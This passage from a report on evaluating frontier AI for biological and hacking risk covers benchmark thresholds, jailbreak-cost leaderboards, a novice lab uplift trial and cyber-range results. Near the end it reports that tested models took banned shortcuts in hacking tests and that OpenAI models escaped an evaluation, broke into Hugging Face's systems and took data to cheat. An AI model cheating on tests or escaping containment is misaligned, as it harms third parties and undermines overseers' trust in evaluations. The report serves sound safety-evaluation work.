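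Suppose a developer had promised to restrict any model that scored at least 50% on the Firefox test. Opus 5 is just above that threshold and scores 24% on ExploitBench, so the new threshold should be no higher than 24%. If the developer chose 60% instead, because its latest model scores 54%, none of these models would trigger the restrictions, although three had already done so under the old threshold. The conversion is rough because it relies on four models from one company, so the developer should choose the lower figure when in doubt.

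For the fifth step, a sensible rule would be to start looking for a replacement when the best model gets half of the attainable marks, and to have it running before any model gets 80%. Complete attacks on ExploitBench rose by about 22 percentage points in three months, and at that rate a developer would have about four months between the two thresholds. Mythos 5.1 passed the halfway mark in September 2026, so a developer using ExploitBench as its trigger should already be looking for the next test.

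## Adding red teaming, uplift trials and overall judgement

Even a benchmark that is still difficult for models tests a model by itself, on tasks written in advance. A developer needs slower and more expensive methods to learn what a person could do with the model, or what the model could do to a whole computer network.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body that the largest developers belong to, describes three types of assessment.

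| Type | Question | What a reassuring result shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Is the new model weaker than, or similar to, one already judged safe? | The new model needs no more protection than the old one | Small differences add up, and old tests may miss new kinds of ability |
| Bottleneck | Can the model do the thing that experts think stops most attackers? | At least one serious obstacle remains | The experts may have picked the wrong obstacle |
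| Threat simulation | Does the model make a large part of a simulated attack succeed? | The model isn't much use in realistic conditions | The trial may be too small or too artificial to reveal a real danger |

In principle, a developer works down the table. It first tries to show that its model is weaker than a safe one. If it can't, it looks for a remaining bottleneck, and if it finds none, it simulates the threat. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that real testing is less orderly.

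Relative comparisons take less work because they mostly use benchmarks, but small differences between models can add up unnoticed. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6, then accepted that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7 in abilities relevant to biological risk. Anthropic put its stronger protections on Opus 4.8 anyway, so little depended on the comparison. Using such comparisons to justify leaving safeguards off would be riskier. If each model scored three points more than the last, within the test's margin of error, the fifth new model would be 15 points ahead of the last one fully evaluated. It's safer to compare every new model with that fully evaluated one, however old it is.

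A bottleneck assessment depends on knowing what stops attackers. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of inventing new biological threats. A model that is bad at inventing them could still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. Testing one model at a time can also miss an attacker who uses two, one for ideas and one for practical details.

Threat simulations don't need an assumption about which obstacle matters, but they cost so much that the Frontier Model Forum suggests running some of them periodically to judge the whole field, rather than for every release. Periodic simulations work better in biology than in hacking, where one new model can make the last simulation obsolete.

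### Two kinds of red teaming

"Red teaming" refers to two different jobs. In one, experts such as virologists probe an unrestricted model to find out what it can do. In the other, people who are good at tricking models attack the safeguards of the version that customers get. As with benchmark scores, a developer should report the two separately.

As an example of the first, the security firm Irregular set OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to work on real software. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. A benchmark built from known flaws couldn't have shown this. But outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Irregular describes the flaws only in general terms, since some may still be present in systems people use.

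For the second job, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers an unusually clear comparison of four models. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran several hundred thousand prompts against them under the same conditions to look for "universal jailbreaks". A universal jailbreak is a reusable way around a model's safeguards that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find one.

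| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every area tested; $24 for hacking alone |

A cost in dollars is easier to relate to a real attacker than a refusal rate is, and a developer could use it as a threshold. But these figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can also post it online, so the next attacker pays nothing.

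The result also depends heavily on what the tester counts. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two strongest models in FAR.AI's comparison, but OpenAI found that it refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own collection of hacking jailbreaks, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. OpenAI's figure is for one set of attempts and appears to cover the model's own refusals, which are one layer of its protections, while FAR.AI looked for an attack that worked repeatedly. A developer that promised its model would refuse 90% of jailbreaks could pass or fail depending on whose jailbreaks it used.

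Red teaming has no obvious stopping point. If six experts find nothing in a week, there may be nothing to find, or they may have missed something that another expert would have tried. A commitment should therefore specify how many people will take part, what skills they have and how long they get. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it.

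### What happened when novices took models into a laboratory

Red teamers are experts, so they can't show what a beginner would manage. OpenAI's o3 had beaten most virologists on VCT by 2025, but, according to METR (2026), it was unclear whether that ability would help a novice do laboratory work. The research group Active Site ran an uplift trial to find out. Luca Righetti, one of the senior authors, had warned in 2024 that sceptics would find objections to this sort of study too.

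*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They got safety training and a short course on using AI models, but no protocols and no help with the equipment.

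The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, which was a significant difference.

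The models may still have helped. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

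The usual formula for comparing two success rates implies that a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise to 12% at the same one-sided significance level. The existing trial already took about 22,000 hours of its participants' time.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore plausible, though it's possible there was none, and a huge benefit looks unlikely for models of that age. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though they didn't finish more often.

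Models that beat experts on VCT did little to help beginners, perhaps because beginners don't always know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Two fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph for the model to interpret. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and participants with and without access both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

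The trial also contradicted the common idea that practical skills are the bottleneck. The researchers expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the people without models managed it. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA or producing the virus. Assembling DNA depends partly on choosing the right fragments and reagents, and the models often got these wrong.

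The trial took place in 2025, and its newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in the last weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 has since scored perfectly on ABC-Bench's DNA fragment design task, excluding attempts it refused. This doesn't show that a beginner could get the same help from the model, but it suggests that one of the main reasons for the null result may no longer apply.

Most other recent trials have involved no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest, and found substantial uplift. But models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the participants weren't getting the most out of the models. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview also involved no laboratory work. Biologists wrote better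 protocols with the model, but none that would have worked.

Testing with written tasks is faster and safer, but it leaves out the part of the work where the laboratory trial showed the least benefit. The laboratory trial also differed from a real attack. It supplied the equipment, the materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find. It also banned study at home and stopped after eight weeks, whereas an attacker could have kept going. Marshall and colleagues conclude that such trials are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model itself.

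### Cyber ranges, and how the hardest one fell

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model attacks from start to finish. Hacking is easier to simulate than biology because the whole attack happens on computers and the tester can repeat it many times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its ranges to test the long chains of steps that hacking puzzles leave out.

| Range | Network | Best results |
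|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended, with a planted way in; 32 steps | Mythos Preview completed it in April 2026. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Undefended | The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life | Basic defences; 23 steps | No model had finished by June 2026; one reached step 21 |
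| Zero Energy | Stronger defences, with no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run |

The first two rows show how much a single model can change between versions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the later version of Mythos Preview was the first to complete both ranges that existed then. A developer that tests an early version and releases a later one may be relying on the wrong result.

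AISI's shorter hacking tasks were already becoming too easy by that point. To keep scores comparable, AISI limited how much text a model could process on each task. Without the limit, success rates were too high to estimate how long a task the models could handle. Such a limit preserves a trend line, but the resulting score can't rule out a dangerous ability, because attackers don't have to observe the limit.

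Zero Energy, a test that was meant to last, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

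Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. The speed of progress surprised AISI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Richer tests can evidently saturate as fast as benchmarks, and they take much longer to replace.

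The range can still be used to compare models that succeed on every run, by measuring how long their runs take and how much they cost. Success rates can't separate the two models, because 12 successes in 12 runs establish with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is at least 78%, and 11 in 11 give almost the same figure. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A release trigger based on a range could therefore specify a cost as well as a success rate, for example a median of less than $1,000 per completed attack.

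The result has some serious limits as evidence about real attacks. AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards. The network had automatic defences, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, and Zorz notes that AISI had also disabled some of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services. A configuration mistake gave the models more access than AISI had intended, so they began in roughly the position of an attacker who was already inside. The next version will test breaking in separately from moving around the network.

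The result may also understate what the models can do. Thesis9 reports that AISI calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had no human helper, and a larger budget or better software around them might have improved their performance.

Somebody needs to read the logs behind range results. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models AISI examined took banned shortcuts in hacking tests. A model that reaches its goal this way may be showing a real skill, but perhaps not the one in the framework.

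The tests themselves can be dangerous. CSIS recounts how OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking evaluation in July 2026 through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat. A developer that promises more realistic hacking tests should also promise to contain them.

### How developers have combined the evidence

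Developers now make their most important decisions by weighing several kinds of evidence. Google DeepMind judges that evidence against two levels, an alert threshold and a higher critical capability level. Marshall and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but not the critical capability level. Google DeepMind added precautionary protections anyway. The alert threshold is much like METR's early-warning threshold, since the company must pay attention when a model reaches it, before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous.

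Google DeepMind also put precautionary protections on the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but FAR.AI could get around that model's safeguards for less than $300. The overall judgement therefore has to draw on red teaming of the safeguards as well as the decision to add them.

In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra. By 17 November, OpenAI had decided that both GPT-6.2 models met that threshold. Outside evidence from AISI's range then supported the decision, because the models had devised and carried out a new attack on a well-defended target, which is one of OpenAI's criteria. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users.

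In November, by contrast, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, for novel weapons, but it still restricts access to the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and hacking, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

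Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. AISI's results make his doubt more convincing. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every completed run with GPT-6 Astra. Anyone watching only the success rate would have had no warning. Counting the steps each model completed might have given some, which is a good reason to record partial progress. In biology, where a realistic trial takes months, a jump could easily happen between trials.

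### Does judgement let a developer choose its answer?

The main objection to holistic evaluation is that a company can usually find support for the conclusion it wants. In the laboratory trial, for example, people with models completed the core tasks slightly less often than people without them, but were ahead at 21 of 22 steps. A developer eager to release its model could accurately cite the first result, and a campaigner could accurately cite the second. If the developer decides which result matters after seeing both, its judgement is very hard to prove wrong. xAI's move to overall judgement in June 2026 is open to this objection, because its framework doesn't specify what result would count against release.

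A fixed score takes that freedom away, but it can be precise and still wrong. If a company had set its limit on VCT at the level of human experts, o3 would have crossed it easily, even though the laboratory trial gives only weak evidence that models of that generation helped beginners. Cybench misled in the opposite direction, because two Claude models got perfect scores despite a large difference in what they could do. A more precise threshold wouldn't have fixed either mistake.

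Experts' judgement has also been wrong in both directions. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core laboratory tasks without models and 27% would with them. The first figure was almost twice the actual rate, and the second was about five times the actual rate. AISI made the opposite mistake when it expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time. Replacing scores with expert opinion therefore doesn't reliably make a developer more cautious or more accurate.

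It seems better to limit the role of judgement. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance so that they can't choose it after seeing the results, and Hong and colleagues did the same. They lowered the threshold for one task after the trial ended, but before they knew which participants had used models, so they couldn't have chosen the change to favour either side. A developer can do something similar by publishing which evidence it will collect, what each result would mean, and who will decide.

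It can also require less evidence for adding a precaution than for removing one. Judgement should be enough to add a precaution, as it was when Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without proof that the model needed them. Removing a precaution, or overruling a threshold that a model has crossed, should require a kind of evidence that the developer specified beforehand. Some unnecessary safeguards will stay in place longer as a result, which seems acceptable for narrow filters but much less so for a rule that stops research altogether.

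### An invented case

Suppose a developer has adopted the virology clause set out earlier, which requires no further action if a model answers fewer than 38 of VCT's 322 questions correctly. Its new model gets 33 right. The developer also gives six biologists 20 hours each with an unrestricted version. Five find nothing worrying. The sixth reports that the model planned a long project well, found two steps in the wrong order, and explained the correction clearly enough for a beginner to follow.

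After hearing this, and before looking at the VCT score, the developer's advisers put the chance that the model could guide a beginner at 30%. How much the low score should reassure them depends on how often a dangerous model would score so low.

If the worry were about troubleshooting, VCT would test it fairly directly. Say that only 5% of models with the dangerous ability would get fewer than 38 right, compared with 60% of harmless models. The chance that this model is dangerous would then be:

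(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 3%

But the biologist was worried about planning, which VCT doesn't test. A model that plans dangerously well might get fewer than 38 right about half the time:

(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 26%

The VCT score would have removed most of a concern about troubleshooting, but it hardly affects a concern about planning. Even a 3% chance is uncomfortably high if the possible harm is an epidemic. The developer therefore shouldn't decide on the VCT score alone. It keeps its filters on, doesn't release the weights, and looks for evidence about planning.

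The developer could ask 100 beginners to plan a harmless project of similar difficulty, half of them using the model, and have biologists grade the plans without knowing who had help. A trial of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a moderate improvement (half a standard deviation in the grades). If the plans were equally poor in both groups, and the sixth biologist couldn't get the same result with other projects, the developer would have a decent argument for dropping the concern.

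A year later, the developer's next model answers 120 of the 322 VCT questions correctly (37%), and six biologists each spend 20 hours testing it and find nothing alarming. This time the concern comes from the score, and the clause requires a full evaluation before release. The developer should include the biologists' reports in that evaluation but can't use them to skip it.
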